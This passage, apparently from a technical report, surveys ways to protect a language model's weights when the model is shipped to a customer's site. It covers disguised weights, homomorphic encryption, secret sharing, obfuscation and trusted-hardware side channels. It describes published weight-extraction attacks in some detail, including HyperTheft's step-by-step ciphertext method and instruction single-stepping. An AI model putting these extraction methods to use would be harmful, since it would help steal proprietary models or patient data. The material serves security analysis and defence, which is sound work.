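The claim of exactly zero information is too strong for the published formulas. Doubling every number in Wᵢ would also double every number in Qᵢ₋₁⁻¹WᵢQᵢ, so the disguise reveals something about the size of the weights. The proofs also consider each layer separately, although the layers share masks. In the attention blocks, which language models use to relate words to each other, the GPU holds N⁻¹WᵥS and S⁻¹WₒN, where Wᵥ and Wₒ are weights and N and S are secret masks. The product of the two, N⁻¹(WᵥWₒ)N, has the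 same eigenvalues as WᵥWₒ, and these could help an attacker recognise which public model the company started from. Neither leak reveals the weights by itself, but a company should want outsiders to try to break Amulet before it relies on it.

### Why a disguise is weaker than encryption

An encrypted file looks random to anyone without the key, but disguised weights keep some of their structure because they have to remain useful for arithmetic. In the small example, the first row of W is (1, 2) and the first row of W′ is (4, 2). The order and size have changed, but one number is still twice the other.

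This matters most if the company made its model by fine-tuning a public one, because fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly. Suppose the public model has the weights

W₀ = [[1.1, 1.9], [3.1, 3.9]]

The second number is larger in both rows of W₀ and smaller in both rows of W′, so the hospital can guess that the TEE swapped the columns. After swapping them back, it looks for the factor that best fits each row to W₀ and gets about 2.03 and 5.02. Dividing by these factors gives

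[[0.98, 1.97], [2.99, 3.99]]

This is much closer to the private weights than W₀ is. The guess could easily be wrong with only two columns, but real layers have hundreds or thousands, and their longer columns are much easier to tell apart.

Reuse is another weakness of these disguises, one that AES-GCM does not have when used correctly. The hospital can study a disguise for months if the TEE keeps it, but if the TEE changes it, the hospital can compare several disguised versions of the same weights. Zhou and colleagues found that changing the disguise more often can therefore make the weights easier to recover.

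### Attacks on disguised weights

*No Privacy Left Outside* (2023) describes an attack on ShadowNet, which disguised weights by reordering them and adding random noise. The noise made the values vary much more widely than real weights do, so the attackers could tell when they had removed it. They then used a public model to work out the original order, without further data.

In 2025, Wang and colleagues showed that five other schemes shared a weakness. If a column is a list of numbers, its direction is the proportion between them. Scaling a column does not change its direction, and reordering only moves it, so each column still points almost the same way as its counterpart in the public model. They proposed ArrowCloak in response. It replaces each column wᵢ with

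pᵢwᵢ + qᵢv

and then shuffles the columns. The secret numbers pᵢ and qᵢ differ between columns, but the mask v is the same for all the columns of a matrix, which keeps the TEE's work small.

Liu and colleagues broke ArrowCloak in August 2026. Every column contains some of v, so an attacker can find v's direction by analysing all the columns together. The attack then removes this direction, matches what remains of the columns with the public model and estimates the scaling. Across six combinations of model and task, it recovered at least 99.92% of the hidden order. The rebuilt classification models gave the same answer as the originals on 94% to 99.5% of test inputs. The attack took about 12 seconds on BERT and needed no queries to the protected model.

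ArrowCloak's designers argued that recovering the weights was as hard as solving Learning with Errors, a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is hard. Liu and colleagues object that the argument runs in the wrong direction. The designers needed to show that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve Learning with Errors, but they only wrote ArrowCloak's equations in a form similar to that problem's.

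Using several mask directions instead of one is an obvious fix. Liu and colleagues tried this on BERT by classifying film reviews as positive or negative. They also counted how much arithmetic the TEE would need, as a share of what it would take to do all the protected multiplications itself.

| Mask directions | Rebuilt model agrees with the original | Extra arithmetic in the TEE |
|---|---|---|
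| 1 | 99.5% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 95.5% | 12.5% |
| 256 | 74.4% | 50% |
| 512 | 48.1% | 100% |

With two possible answers, 48% is about as good as guessing, but by that point the TEE is doing as much arithmetic as it would without the GPU.

Zhou and colleagues reached a broader result in September 2026. They showed that the disguises in seven published schemes, including ArrowCloak, are all special cases of

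W′ = (W + S + L)DΠ

where S alters a few individual weights, L adds masks along a few shared directions, D scales the columns and Π reorders them. Combining these operations in any number or order gives a formula of the same form, so adding more of them does not create a new kind of protection.

The Collapse attack compares several disguised versions of the same weights to remove L, then uses the public model and a small amount of labelled data to undo the rest of the disguise. In tests on five of the schemes and on the full formula, the copied models reached about 90% accuracy on average. An attacker with the readable weights got 91%, and one with only the public model and the same labelled data got 62.5%.

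### How designers have replied

Zhou and colleagues propose a stronger disguise that mixes the columns with each other and the rows too. Against Collapse, it reduced the average accuracy of the copied models to 62% and took about as much time as ArrowCloak. On one task with a small Qwen model, however, the copy still reached 67%, compared with 51% without the disguised weights. They tested only the original version of Collapse, not one adapted to the new disguise, and do not claim that the disguise is secure in general.

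*MirageNet* (2026) disguises image-recognition models by mixing fake filters with the real ones and shuffling the channels. The TEE keeps the information needed to undo this. Neither of the two 2026 attacks was tested on MirageNet or Amulet, so the security of both schemes remains uncertain, especially since ArrowCloak also withstood the attack it was designed to stop.

*TEESlice* (2024) warns that stronger attackers may recover more from partitioned models than current tests suggest. A different defence is to give the GPU no private weights. TEESlice does this by keeping private slices of the layers inside the TEE, but according to Mao and colleagues it requires retraining the model. LoRATEE, which Li and colleagues described in 2025, applies the idea to a public model with a private adapter. The TEE runs the adapter, and the GPU multiplies masked data by the public weights, much as in Slalom.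 Its tests used a simulated SGX enclave, so they are a poor guide to speed on real hardware.

If the hospital's model is a public one with a private adapter, keeping the adapter in the TEE is safer. A company that trained its whole model from scratch can't do this, because all of its weights are private. Its advantage is that the hospital has no public version to compare with the disguised one. When Liu and colleagues gave their attack an unrelated model of the same design, the attack recovered only 0.09% of the hidden order. That advantage would probably disappear if an older version of the company's model leaked.

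## Computing without ever decrypting

A determined hospital can still attack both disguised weights and protected hardware. The strictest position on zero-plaintext deployment is therefore that only computing on encrypted numbers can keep plaintext off a hostile server entirely. If the server cannot decrypt those numbers, it doesn't matter who made the chip, owns the building or has the administrator's password.

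Homomorphic encryption comes closest to computing without ever decrypting, because a single server can compute on ciphertexts. Secret sharing splits each number among several servers so that none of them can read it alone. Program obfuscation would turn the whole model into a program that anyone could run but nobody could reverse-engineer.

### Arithmetic on ciphertexts

A homomorphic encryption scheme has operations on ciphertexts that correspond to addition and multiplication of the numbers inside them. Avitan, Baruch and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data*, describe the property in this way:

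Dec(Enc(a) ⊕ Enc(b)) = a + b + ε

Dec(Enc(a) ⊙ Enc(b)) = a × b + ε

Here ⊕ and ⊙ are the operations on ciphertexts, and ε is a small error. The server also receives evaluation keys, which let it perform these operations but not decrypt anything.

Most recent work on running language models under encryption uses a scheme called CKKS. One CKKS ciphertext holds a long list of numbers (32,768 at a common setting), and each operation acts on all of them at once. The server can also rotate the list to combine numbers from different positions. These operations are enough to multiply a list by a matrix of weights.

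Each multiplication uses up part of a ciphertext's limited budget. When the budget runs out, the server has to restore it with a procedure called bootstrapping, which does not decrypt the numbers. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one bootstrap took about 19 milliseconds on an H100. A large model needs many of them.

CKKS is also limited to sums and products. A language model has other steps, such as softmax, which turns scores into proportions that add up to one. The designer has to replace these steps with polynomial approximations, which are accurate only within a chosen range. A wider range usually needs a longer polynomial and therefore more multiplications.

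Even choosing the most likely next token is difficult, because it normally requires comparing tens of thousands of encrypted scores. Avitan and colleagues avoid these comparisons by repeatedly stretching the scores until only the highest is clearly above zero. Their method was 24 to 35 times faster than earlier ones.

### Encrypted inputs and encrypted weights

Most encrypted inference, like *Cerium*, encrypts the query and leaves the weights readable. The company can ship its model without exposing it only in the reverse arrangement, where it encrypts the weights with its own key and the hospital uses them on readable records.

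*nGraph-HE* (2018) mentioned the reverse arrangement, with encrypted weights, but few systems have implemented it. *FHEON* (2025) describes readable weights on the server as typical and mentions encrypted weights only as a possible extension. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats the weights as public.

A protocol can encrypt the customer's data without protecting the model's weights. In *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* (September 2026), Galanopoulos, Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares ran a DNA-analysis model with about 100 million weights on an encrypted DNA sequence, but they state that "model confidentiality is not claimed". The server holds the weights in readable form, and the protocol also exposes them to the customer. To avoid approximating difficult steps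 with polynomials, the server sends intermediate results to the customer, who decrypts them, computes the step exactly and encrypts the result again. The customer therefore sees the input and output of each short stretch of the network, and can work out the weights one stretch at a time.

Encrypting the inputs could still suit a hospital whose rules allow encrypted records to leave the building, provided the server handled every step itself. But the company would then be offering an API instead of shipping its model.

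### Running an encrypted model on readable records

Intoci, Sav and colleagues (2023), in *slytHErin*, built a framework that supports both arrangements. They suggest encrypted weights for customers who want to try a model on their own data before buying it. In the hospital example it would work as follows:

1. The company encrypts the weights with its own public key and sends them to the hospital.
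2. The hospital runs the encrypted model on its readable records and gets an encrypted result.
3. The hospital masks the result with an encryption of zero under a temporary key of its own, and sends it to the company.
4. The company removes its own layer of encryption with its private key. The hospital's mask is still in place, so the company can't read the result.
5. The company returns the masked result, and the hospital removes the mask.

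The company has to take part in decrypting every result, so it can count queries or cut off a customer who has stopped paying. But the hospital can't use the model when the connection is down. A language model can increase this reliance on the company because it writes one token at a time. For a 300-token summary, the hospital would have to either request 300 decryptions or choose every token under encryption.

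Intoci and colleagues tested the method on a 50-layer network with about a million weights, which recognises handwritten digits. A batch of 585 images took 2,700 seconds on a 12-core processor, or about 4.6 seconds per image. With readable weights and encrypted images, the same batch took 2,497 seconds, so encrypting the weights instead of the images took about 8% longer.

This difference is surprisingly small. After the first layer, both the intermediate results and the weights are encrypted, and *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026) notes that multiplying two ciphertexts takes substantially more computation than other homomorphic operations. The difference is probably small because bootstrapping and the polynomials took up most of the time in both arrangements. It could be larger in a language model, which has far more weights to multiply.

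Storage would also be a problem. Galanopoulos and colleagues used ciphertexts with two polynomials of 65,536 coefficients each, and each coefficient had about 710 bits. If the company encrypted its weights at the same settings, with 32,768 weights in each ciphertext, the size per weight would be

2 × 65,536 × 710 ÷ 8 ÷ 32,768 ≈ 355 bytes

The readable model uses two bytes per weight. The 140-gigabyte example would therefore grow to about 25 terabytes. Compression could shrink the file, but the hospital's GPUs would still have to read a very large file for every token.

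### Current running times

*HE-OFT* (Kanpak, Sav and Küpçü, 2026) encrypts a transformer's weights only in the last layer, which is a classifier that several organisations train together without any of them seeing it. The earlier layers are a public model, which each organisation runs unencrypted with its own private additions. The organisation then encrypts that model's output and sends it to a server, which applies the encrypted last layer.

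| Source | Model and input | What was encrypted | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, 128 private tokens | Input | 94.5 seconds on one H100, 25.3 on eight |
| Fan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, 128 tokens | Input | 366.4 seconds on one H100 |
| Galanopoulos and colleagues | DNA model with 100 million weights, 103 tokens | Input | 6,683 seconds on one accelerator, with the customer's help |
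| Kanpak and colleagues | Last layer of a text or image classifier, one query | Weights and their input | 443 to 1,713 seconds on one processor core, 56 to 255 with a GPU's help |
| Intoci and colleagues | 50-layer network with a million weights, 585 images | Weights | 2,700 seconds on a 12-core processor |

The Llama times cover only one pass over the prompt, not a full answer. They are falling quickly. BERT took 24.6 seconds on an A100, an older GPU, in tests by You and colleagues, compared with 602 seconds reported for an earlier system. But the weights were readable in all of these language-model tests, and the company would need to run a large model with every weight encrypted, so the best Llama times are an optimistic guide to how long that would take.

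### Secrecy without attestation

As long as the hospital has only ciphertexts and evaluation keys, the company does not need to check which machine or software the hospital uses, because an altered program would still compute on unreadable numbers. The company also does not need a key broker or signed measurements, because it releases no decryption key. The weights are safe as long as nobody can solve ring learning with errors, a variant of the learning with errors problem that ArrowCloak's designers invoked.

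To give the hospital a readable answer, the company must decrypt a ciphertext without knowing what is in it. A dishonest hospital could therefore send some of the encrypted weights instead of a result. Intoci and colleagues rule this out by assuming that both parties follow the protocol.

The company cannot screen such requests by examining the ciphertext. Kanpak and colleagues prove that if a key holder could tell a row of weights from a genuine answer in this way, the encryption would already be broken. Their proof covers a server that presents ciphertexts to a group of key holders, but the same reasoning applies to the company and the hospital. In slytHErin, the company cannot examine the decrypted result either, because the hospital has masked it.

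At 32,768 weights per ciphertext, the hospital could extract all 70 billion weights with about 2.1 million dishonest requests. If every token needs a decryption, generating just 7,100 summaries of 300 tokens each would involve as many requests.

The hospital might also obtain the key itself. *Verifiable Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2023) explains that a malformed ciphertext can decrypt to part of the secret key. According to *Teaching an Old Dog New Tricks* (2024), an attacker may only need to learn whether decryption succeeded, for example by watching whether the key holder sends the request again. *Reaction Attack on CKKS Deployments with Asymptotically Optimal Query Complexity* (2026) describes such an attack and concludes that homomorphic encryption alone is insufficient when an attacker can observe these reactions. The key holder in these papers is a customer with private data, but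 in the hospital example it is the company, whose key decrypts the whole model.

CKKS has a further weakness because its results are approximate. The small error in a decrypted result depends on the secret key, and an attacker who sees the error can use it to recover the key. The key holder can hide the error by adding random noise. But Kanpak and colleagues acknowledge that their system adds much less noise than their security proof requires. At their settings, the required amount would have erased the answer.

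The company therefore needs proof that each ciphertext it decrypts is the output of the approved calculation. It could repeat the calculation and compare the results, but that would require the hospital's records and as much computation as the original run. A zero-knowledge proof would let the hospital show that it ran the calculation correctly without revealing the records. However, Allen and colleagues cite a benchmark in which proving one run of an unencrypted network with about 18 million weights took around a minute. The example model is almost 4,000 times larger, and encryption would multiply the amount of arithmetic to prove.

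*Teaching an Old Dog New Tricks* proposes using commodity hardware to verify the calculation. This would probably take much less computation than a mathematical proof, but it would require some trust in hardware, which homomorphic encryption was supposed to make unnecessary. If the hospital could make the hardware approve a false result, it could ask the company to decrypt the weights.

### Splitting the weights between servers

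Secret sharing works with ordinary numbers instead of large ciphertexts. Suppose a weight is 7 and the input is 5. All arithmetic is modulo 11, so we keep only the remainder after dividing by 11.

The company splits 7 into two shares, 3 for server A and 4 for server B. Each server multiplies its share by the input, 5, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 11. Server A gets 15, which leaves 4, and server B gets 20, which leaves 9. The two results add up to 13, which leaves 2. The direct calculation, 7 × 5 = 35, also leaves 2.

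Because the company chose the 3 at random, it reveals nothing about the weight to server A. Server B's share could be any number from 0 to 10, so the weight could be too. Real systems use a much larger modulus so that the true result fits.

In this example, both servers can see the input. If the hospital also wants to hide the 5, it can split it into 9 and 7, which add up to 16 and leave 5. But the product is now

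(3 + 4) × (9 + 7)

and includes 3 × 7 and 4 × 9. Each of these needs one number from each server, so neither server can compute them alone.

The usual solution is to prepare random numbers a and b and their product c in advance, and to split all three between the servers. For a weight w and an input x, the servers reveal w − a and x − b to each other. These look random, because a and b are. The servers then use the formula

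wx = c + (w − a)b + (x − b)a + (w − a)(x − b)

If a is 2 and b is 6, then c is 12, which is 1 modulo 11. The revealed numbers are 7 − 2 = 5 and 5 − 6 = −1, which is 10 modulo 11. The formula gives 1 + 30 + 20 + 50 = 101, which is 2 modulo 11, as before. Each server can compute its share of this sum without further messages.

The servers need fresh random numbers for every multiplication. *FuseFSS* (2026) warns that if two secret values had the same mask, anyone who saw both masked values could subtract them and learn the difference between the secrets.

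### Keeping the servers apart

If servers A and B pool their shares, they can add 3 and 4 and recover the weight. Secret sharing therefore works only if the servers do not collude. *FuseFSS*, for example, assumes that an attacker controls at most one of its two servers and that this server still follows the protocol. If the hospital ran both servers, the company would have no protection.

The company could run server B itself. The hospital would then hold one random-looking share of each weight, and the company would hold one random-looking share of each patient record. Neither side could benefit from colluding without giving up its own secret. But the company would have to stay online and do about half the computing for every question.

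A system that uses secret sharing may still expose the weights to the server that runs the model. In *SecMoE* (2026), the server holds the weights in plaintext, and the protocol protects the customer's data from the server. *FuseFSS* treats the weights as public unless it specifies otherwise. *SecureRouter* (2026) is closer to what the company needs because it aims to protect both the weights and the data.

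Communication is the main overhead. The servers can add shares without exchanging any messages, but multiplying two secret numbers requires an exchange, and non-linear steps usually require several. To apply ReLU, for instance, the servers must determine which numbers are negative, which neither can do from its own share alone. The DNA model that Galanopoulos and colleagues tested processes about 1.55 million values in non-linear steps for a single 103-token input. The servers can send many values together, but they must wait for each other before starting the next step.

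*EncFormer* (2026) identifies this repeated interaction as the largest source of overhead in systems that rely only on secret sharing and similar protocols. Hybrid systems use homomorphic encryption for the large matrix multiplications and switch to these protocols for the non-linear steps, but converting between the two also takes time.

The best-known running time for a large model comes from PUMA, a secret-sharing system that Allen and colleagues describe as the state of the art. PUMA took about five minutes per token to run LLaMA-7B, which has a tenth as many weights as the example model. At that speed, a 300-token summary would take about 25 hours.

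Cooperation between servers can also speed up homomorphic encryption. In a test by Intoci and colleagues, three model owners each held a share of the decryption key, so none could decrypt anything alone. A short exchange of messages between the owners replaced bootstrapping. The digit-recognition network then took 2.1 seconds per image, less than half as long as on the customer's own machine, even though both the weights and the images were encrypted. The arrangement is secure only if at least one of the three refuses to collude.

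### Programs that nobody can take apart

Homomorphic encryption gives the hospital an answer that only the company can decrypt, and secret sharing needs a second server for every question. The hospital could run an ideally obfuscated model offline as an ordinary program and read the answers directly, but it would learn no more from the code than from asking questions through an API. Commercial tools that rename variables and scramble a program's structure make the code harder to read, but they offer no such guarantee.

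Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2001), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, proved that no method can achieve this for every program. Their argument uses two small programs that share two long random secrets, α and β:

- Program C returns β if its input is α, and otherwise returns 0.
- Program D takes another program as its input and runs it on α. If the result is β, D returns 1, and otherwise it returns 0.

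Someone who can only send queries to C and D has almost no chance of guessing α, so to them C looks like a program that always returns 0. But someone who has an obfuscated copy of C can give it to D as input. The copy must still work as C does, so D returns 1, which shows that C does not always return 0. Barak and colleagues then combined C and D into one program to show that an obfuscated copy of a single program can also reveal something that queries alone would not.

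These programs are contrived, and it may still be possible to obfuscate some neural networks. But the result means that the company can't rely on a method that works for every program.

The same paper proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs are the same size and always give the same outputs, nobody should be able to tell which one an obfuscated version came from. Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed in 2020 how to achieve this in theory under assumptions that many cryptographers consider sound.

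Indistinguishability obfuscation, the weaker goal, does not guarantee that the weights stay secret. For example, the company could swap two neurons in a layer, together with their connections, without changing the network's answers. The obfuscation would hide which version the company started from, but knowing that would be of little use to the hospital. If every program that gives the model's answers also reveals its weights, the obfuscated one will too.

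The known constructions are also far too slow to handle a model with billions of weights, because they wrap even simple programs in many layers of computationally intensive cryptography.

### What the hospital can still see

A server that computes on encrypted or secret-shared weights needs a list of operations in order. The hospital would therefore learn the number and width of the layers, and the polynomials that replace the non-linear steps. The number of ciphertexts also reveals the model's approximate size, as the length of an ordinary encrypted file does. The company could add dummy layers or extra ciphertexts to hide these details, but each addition would slow down an already very slow system.

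These methods also don't stop the hospital from using the model's answers to build an imitation, which is easiest if the answers include detailed scores. Kanpak and colleagues therefore return only the name of the most likely category, though they accept that a persistent attacker could still copy their classifier. The company can't restrict its output this much, because the hospital is paying for whole summaries.

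## What running code and weights leak from protected hardware

Computing on encrypted weights is still far too slow for a large language model, so a company that ships one to the hospital will probably rely on protected hardware. The hospital's administrators cannot read the confidential VM's memory, but they control when it runs and can time its operations. Several vendors promised that TEEs would keep code confidential under these conditions. In 2022, Puddu and colleagues found no published test of those promises.

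### Stepping through a program

An operating system regularly interrupts running programs so that others can have a turn. Puddu and colleagues used these interruptions to take measurements. The attacker sets a timer so that the enclave stops after a single instruction, records what is visible from outside, lets the next instruction run and stops the enclave again. Each stop yields one measurement with four features:

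- how long the instruction took
- whether it read memory, wrote to memory or did neither
- whether it used the stack, where a program keeps temporary values
- whether it jumped to another part of the program

The attacker can learn about memory use without decrypting anything. The host manages the tables that map the program's addresses to physical memory, and the processor marks in those tables which pages the program has read or written.

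Puddu and colleagues assumed an attacker who controls the host's system software but sees only one run and cannot choose its timing or inputs. This attacker can't average out noise over many runs, which a hospital administrator often could. But they also assumed timings accurate to 10 processor clock cycles, while published attacks usually manage 40 to 100.

For each measurement, the attacker lists every instruction that could have produced it. If the list has only one entry, the attacker has recovered the instruction, but a list of several hundred is of little use.

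### Native code and WebAssembly

Puddu and colleagues compared native x86 code, which Intel and AMD processors execute directly, with WebAssembly running on WAMR, a small open-source runtime. They compiled the same short loop, whose main step multiplies two numbers, into both forms.

On x86, the multiplication is one instruction, so the attacker gets one measurement. That measurement does little to identify the instruction, because hundreds of others are also quick and neither access memory nor jump. WAMR uses nine x86 instructions for the WebAssembly equivalent, so the attacker gets nine measurements in a row. The attacker also has fewer possibilities to consider, because WebAssembly has only 172 core instructions and x86 has roughly 6 to 14 times as many.

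| | Native x86 | WebAssembly on WAMR |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements for one multiplication | 1 | 9, plus 33 while WAMR loads the program |
| Candidates for that multiplication | 581 | 6, or 4 during loading |
| Instructions in the loop recovered with certainty | None | 85% |
| Whole instruction set | About 80% have more than 100 candidates | Almost 80% have one or two candidates |

According to the paper's introduction, about 80% of WebAssembly instructions can be identified with full confidence. In the detailed results, almost 80% is the share narrowed to at most two candidates, so the share narrowed to exactly one may be lower. The gap between WebAssembly and x86 code is large on either figure. Puddu and colleagues also considered an unrealistically strong attacker, who has perfect timings and can see which of the processor's arithmetic units are busy. Even this attacker could identify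 at most about 10% of x86 instructions.

They then attacked complete WebAssembly programs in an SGX enclave. From a single run, they recovered with certainty 46% of the instructions in a C program that performs mathematical and cryptographic functions, and 49% of those in a chess engine. These figures come from the loading phase, when WAMR reads the whole program in order before running it. Stepping through this phase took a couple of minutes and exposed even code that the run never uses. Stepping through the execution of either program took about 10 hours and revealed around 28% of the instructions.

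Recovering half of a program's instructions does not give an attacker a working copy, and the attack does not recover constants, such as a threshold that the company has tuned. But most WebAssembly instructions always act on the latest values on the stack, so an engineer who knows the operation can work out most of what happened. Recognising code that is already public is easier still. Puddu and colleagues copied ten arithmetic functions from a cryptocurrency program into small test programs, and matched each one to the trace of the full program. The hospital could use the same method to check whether the company's secret program contains a library with a known flaw.

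In November 2022, Puddu and colleagues reported their results to four projects that promised code confidentiality. Edgeless acknowledged the paper but took no further steps. Enarx was researching mitigations, and Scone said it was working on the problem. Veracruz replied that side channels were outside its threat model, but it was clarifying its documentation about the risk. Ménétrey and colleagues make a similar promise for TWINE, but loading the code after attestation protects only the file, and an attacker can still observe the code as it runs.

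### Later attacks and defences

Puddu and colleagues expected their WebAssembly results to apply to AMD's confidential VMs too. Berthilsson and Gehrmann (2025) tested this in *Lost in the Pages*, using the same runtime on a current version of SEV-SNP. They correctly identified 67% to 78% of the executed instructions in seven builds of three programs. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones because they count every best guess that was correct, while Puddu and colleagues counted only instructions they could identify with certainty.

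The new attack also used the addresses of memory pages. WAMR looks up each instruction in a table before executing it, so the attacker can find the page that holds the table and tell where one WebAssembly instruction ends and the next begins. Leaving out the timings reduced the success rate by only 8% to 15%, so making them noisier would not stop the attack.

In a quick test, single-stepping made a run of about seven million instructions take 38.7 seconds instead of 22 milliseconds, about 1,740 times as long. A cloud customer would probably notice the slowdown, but the company might not, because the people who would normally report a slow server are the hospital's own staff.

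Two defences for SGX, AEX-Notify and TLBlur, interfere with single-stepping and hide page accesses, but they depend on features that AMD processors don't have. For AMD machines, Berthilsson and Gehrmann suggest two defences, which they did not test. One is to shuffle the runtime's layout in every build, so that patterns from one copy don't fit another. The other is to compile the secret program to native code.

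### What this means for Python

Much AI serving software is written in Python, which normally runs on an interpreter. Neither study attacked Python, so any conclusion about it is an inference. Puddu and colleagues expected it to leak a similar amount, because a Python interpreter also executes many native instructions for each program instruction, and its designers did not try to hide which program instruction is being processed. But the same Python instruction can take different paths through the interpreter depending on the data, which might make the patterns harder to match.

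The loss may also be limited. Much of a typical serving program is public, and the heavy arithmetic happens in native libraries and on the GPU, which neither study covered. If the company has a valuable scheduling method written in Python, rewriting that part in a language that compiles to native code would be safer. The company should compile the code before shipping it, because a compiler inside the confidential VM has to read the secret program piece by piece and could leak it in the way WAMR's loader does.

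Compiling a model to native code does not necessarily hide its architecture. In *DNN Latency Sequencing*, Park, Kong and colleagues (2026) single-stepped models running in SGX enclaves with three public machine-learning libraries. They had copies of the libraries, so they did not need to identify individual instructions. Each type of layer calls different functions, and each function has a recognisable sequence of timings. From these sequences, they reconstructed the number, types and settings of the layers with 93.6% accuracy for ONNX Runtime, 96.4% for TensorFlow Lite and 97.3% for Darknet.

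The attack requires running the model repeatedly and averaging the measurements, which the hospital can do. The test models ran entirely on the CPU, so the attack's accuracy could be quite different for a language model on a GPU. Still, a company that considers its architecture secret should not assume that a TEE hides it.

### Ciphertext that repeats

Weights are harder to recover than code, because most neural networks perform the same operations in the same order whatever their weights are. Researchers found another source of information in the way AMD processors encrypt memory. AMD explains in its guidance on ciphertext visibility that the same plaintext at the same location always produces the same ciphertext. For a 16-byte block with value v at address a, the ciphertext is

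c = P(v ⊕ m) ⊕ m, where m = T(a)

Here P is the cipher with the VM's key, T turns the address into a mask m, and ⊕ combines two values bit by bit. The formula has no input that changes with every write, so if the program writes 0, 0 and 7 to one address, the ciphertext stays the same after the second write and changes after the third. Encryption that varied with every write would avoid this, but it would need extra memory and time to keep a counter for each block.

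The attacker also has to see the ciphertext. As Wilke explains in a doctoral thesis, Intel's SGX and TDX stop host software from reading or writing it, while SEV-SNP prevents only writing.

In *HyperTheft*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2024) used this channel to steal a model's functionality. The leak comes from the model's intermediate results, which change as it runs but often repeat. ReLU, for example, turns every negative number into zero. Which results repeat depends partly on the weights. The ciphertexts of the weights themselves reveal nothing new, since the weights do not change after loading.

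The attack works like this:

1. The attacker collects data of the same general kind as the protected model uses, such as chest X-rays, and trains many small models on different tasks.
2. While each model runs, the attacker records a 1 whenever a write leaves the ciphertext unchanged and a 0 whenever it changes.
3. The attacker trains another network, called a hypernetwork, to turn such a record into weights for a substitute model that can do the same task.
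4. The attacker records the protected model during one run and gives the record to the hypernetwork.

The attacker does not need to know the protected model's architecture or send it any queries. For a model that chooses between several categories, they need at least one run for each category. The attack produces different weights that do a similar job, rather than a copy of the originals.

On chest X-rays with two possible diagnoses, the protected models were 90% to 95% accurate and the substitutes were 83% to 89% accurate. On photographs in ten categories, a single small substitute was 68% to 73% accurate. When 21 substitutes voted on each photograph, they were 91% to 94% accurate, about the same as the protected model.

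These results are serious for a company that ships a small diagnostic model, but they do not show that a hospital could recover a large language model. Yuan and colleagues mostly attacked small image classifiers running on a CPU. The largest type of model they tested was a vision transformer, and they recovered only some of its layers and assumed the rest were public. They also simulated many of the recordings because the measuring tool did not work with current AMD firmware. The simulation matched the tool on programs that both could run. A model that writes summaries must contain far more information than one that answers yes or no. On a confidential GPU, most intermediate results also stay in GPU memory that the host cannot read, so the published attack would probably miss them.

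The same channel can expose the data owner's data. In *CIPHERSTEAL*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2025) used it to recover the inputs of protected networks. If the hospital rents its server, the hosting company could learn about the patients this way.

### What ciphertext hiding changes

AMD has since added ciphertext hiding, which keeps the hypervisor from seeing a confidential VM's encrypted memory. AMD states in its response to *SNPeek* (2026), a toolkit for measuring such leaks, that the feature is available on Zen 5 processors and addresses ciphertext visibility. AMD's list of features by generation shows that it was introduced after the EPYC 8004 and 9004 series, so a hospital server with one of those processors does not have it. The company deploying the model should require a newer processor and confirm that the feature is on before its broker releases a key.

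On those processors, HyperTheft can no longer record ciphertext by reading memory through the hypervisor. An attacker with equipment on the memory bus might still collect it. Yuan and colleagues propose adding slight random noise to intermediate results before the processor writes them to memory, so that equal results no longer produce the same ciphertext. This could protect older servers too, but they did not test it or measure its effect on accuracy.

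Ciphertext hiding does not hide page accesses or how long instructions take. Zen 5 also restricts the hypervisor's use of the processor's performance counters, but AMD considers all the techniques in the SNPeek study to be known and outside the threats that SEV-SNP is meant to stop. In *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels*, AMD takes the same position on attacks through the settings that divide cache and memory bandwidth between VMs. Researchers have also extracted encryption keys by reading the processor's power meter, and AMD offers a setting that stops the hypervisor from reading it.

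Newer processors can have flaws too. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD* (2026) describes an attack in which a malicious hypervisor uses an undocumented control bit to interfere with a protected VM's stack. Affected processors include the Zen 5-based EPYC 9005 series. StackWarp breaks isolation that AMD promises, but AMD leaves ordinary side channels to programmers, advising them to use algorithms whose running time does not depend on secrets and to avoid memory accesses that depend on secrets.

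### Hiding which memory a program uses

Whether memory accesses reveal a secret depends on the calculation. An ordinary matrix multiplication reads every weight in a fixed order, so the addresses are the same for any weight matrix of the same shape. A program that skips zero weights to save time may reveal where the zeros are. Language models also look up each token of a prompt in a table, and the address shows roughly which row the program read, which narrows down the token.

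A library's implementation details can also expose weights. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) describes an attack on the non-linear functions applied after each layer's multiplication. Some implementations of these functions access different memory depending on their input. By tracing these accesses in an SGX enclave, the attack recovered the weights and biases (the constants added after multiplication) of a network's first layer with an average error below 1%. Unlike HyperTheft, it closely approximates the actual weights, though only for one layer.

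Oblivious RAM, which Oded Goldreich and Rafail Ostrovsky developed to protect software, is a general defence against this kind of leakage. *Software Protection and Simulation on Oblivious RAMs* (1996) describes a protected processor running an encrypted program from memory that an attacker can watch. Oblivious RAM is meant to make any two programs that access memory equally often look the same to the attacker.

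The simplest method is to read and rewrite the whole memory for every access. This hides the address perfectly but is hopelessly slow for a large memory. Path ORAM, a later design by Emil Stefanov and colleagues (2013), arranges the memory as a tree and assigns each block of data to a random path from the root to a leaf:

1. The processor looks up the block's path in a private table.
2. It reads every block on that path, including dummies.
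3. It assigns the wanted block to a new random path.
4. It encrypts all the blocks afresh and writes back as many as fit, keeping any others in private memory.

If the program needs the same block again, it reads an unrelated path. The attacker sees a series of random paths and can't tell whether two accesses were for the same block.

If the company stored its 140-gigabyte model this way in blocks of 4,096 bytes, it would have about 34 million blocks and need a tree with about 26 levels. With room for four blocks at each point in the tree, each access would read 104 blocks and write 104 back. A single pass through all the weights would then move about 29 terabytes instead of 140 gigabytes, not counting the work of maintaining the private table. Goldreich and Ostrovsky proved that, in their model, the overhead must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the memory's size.

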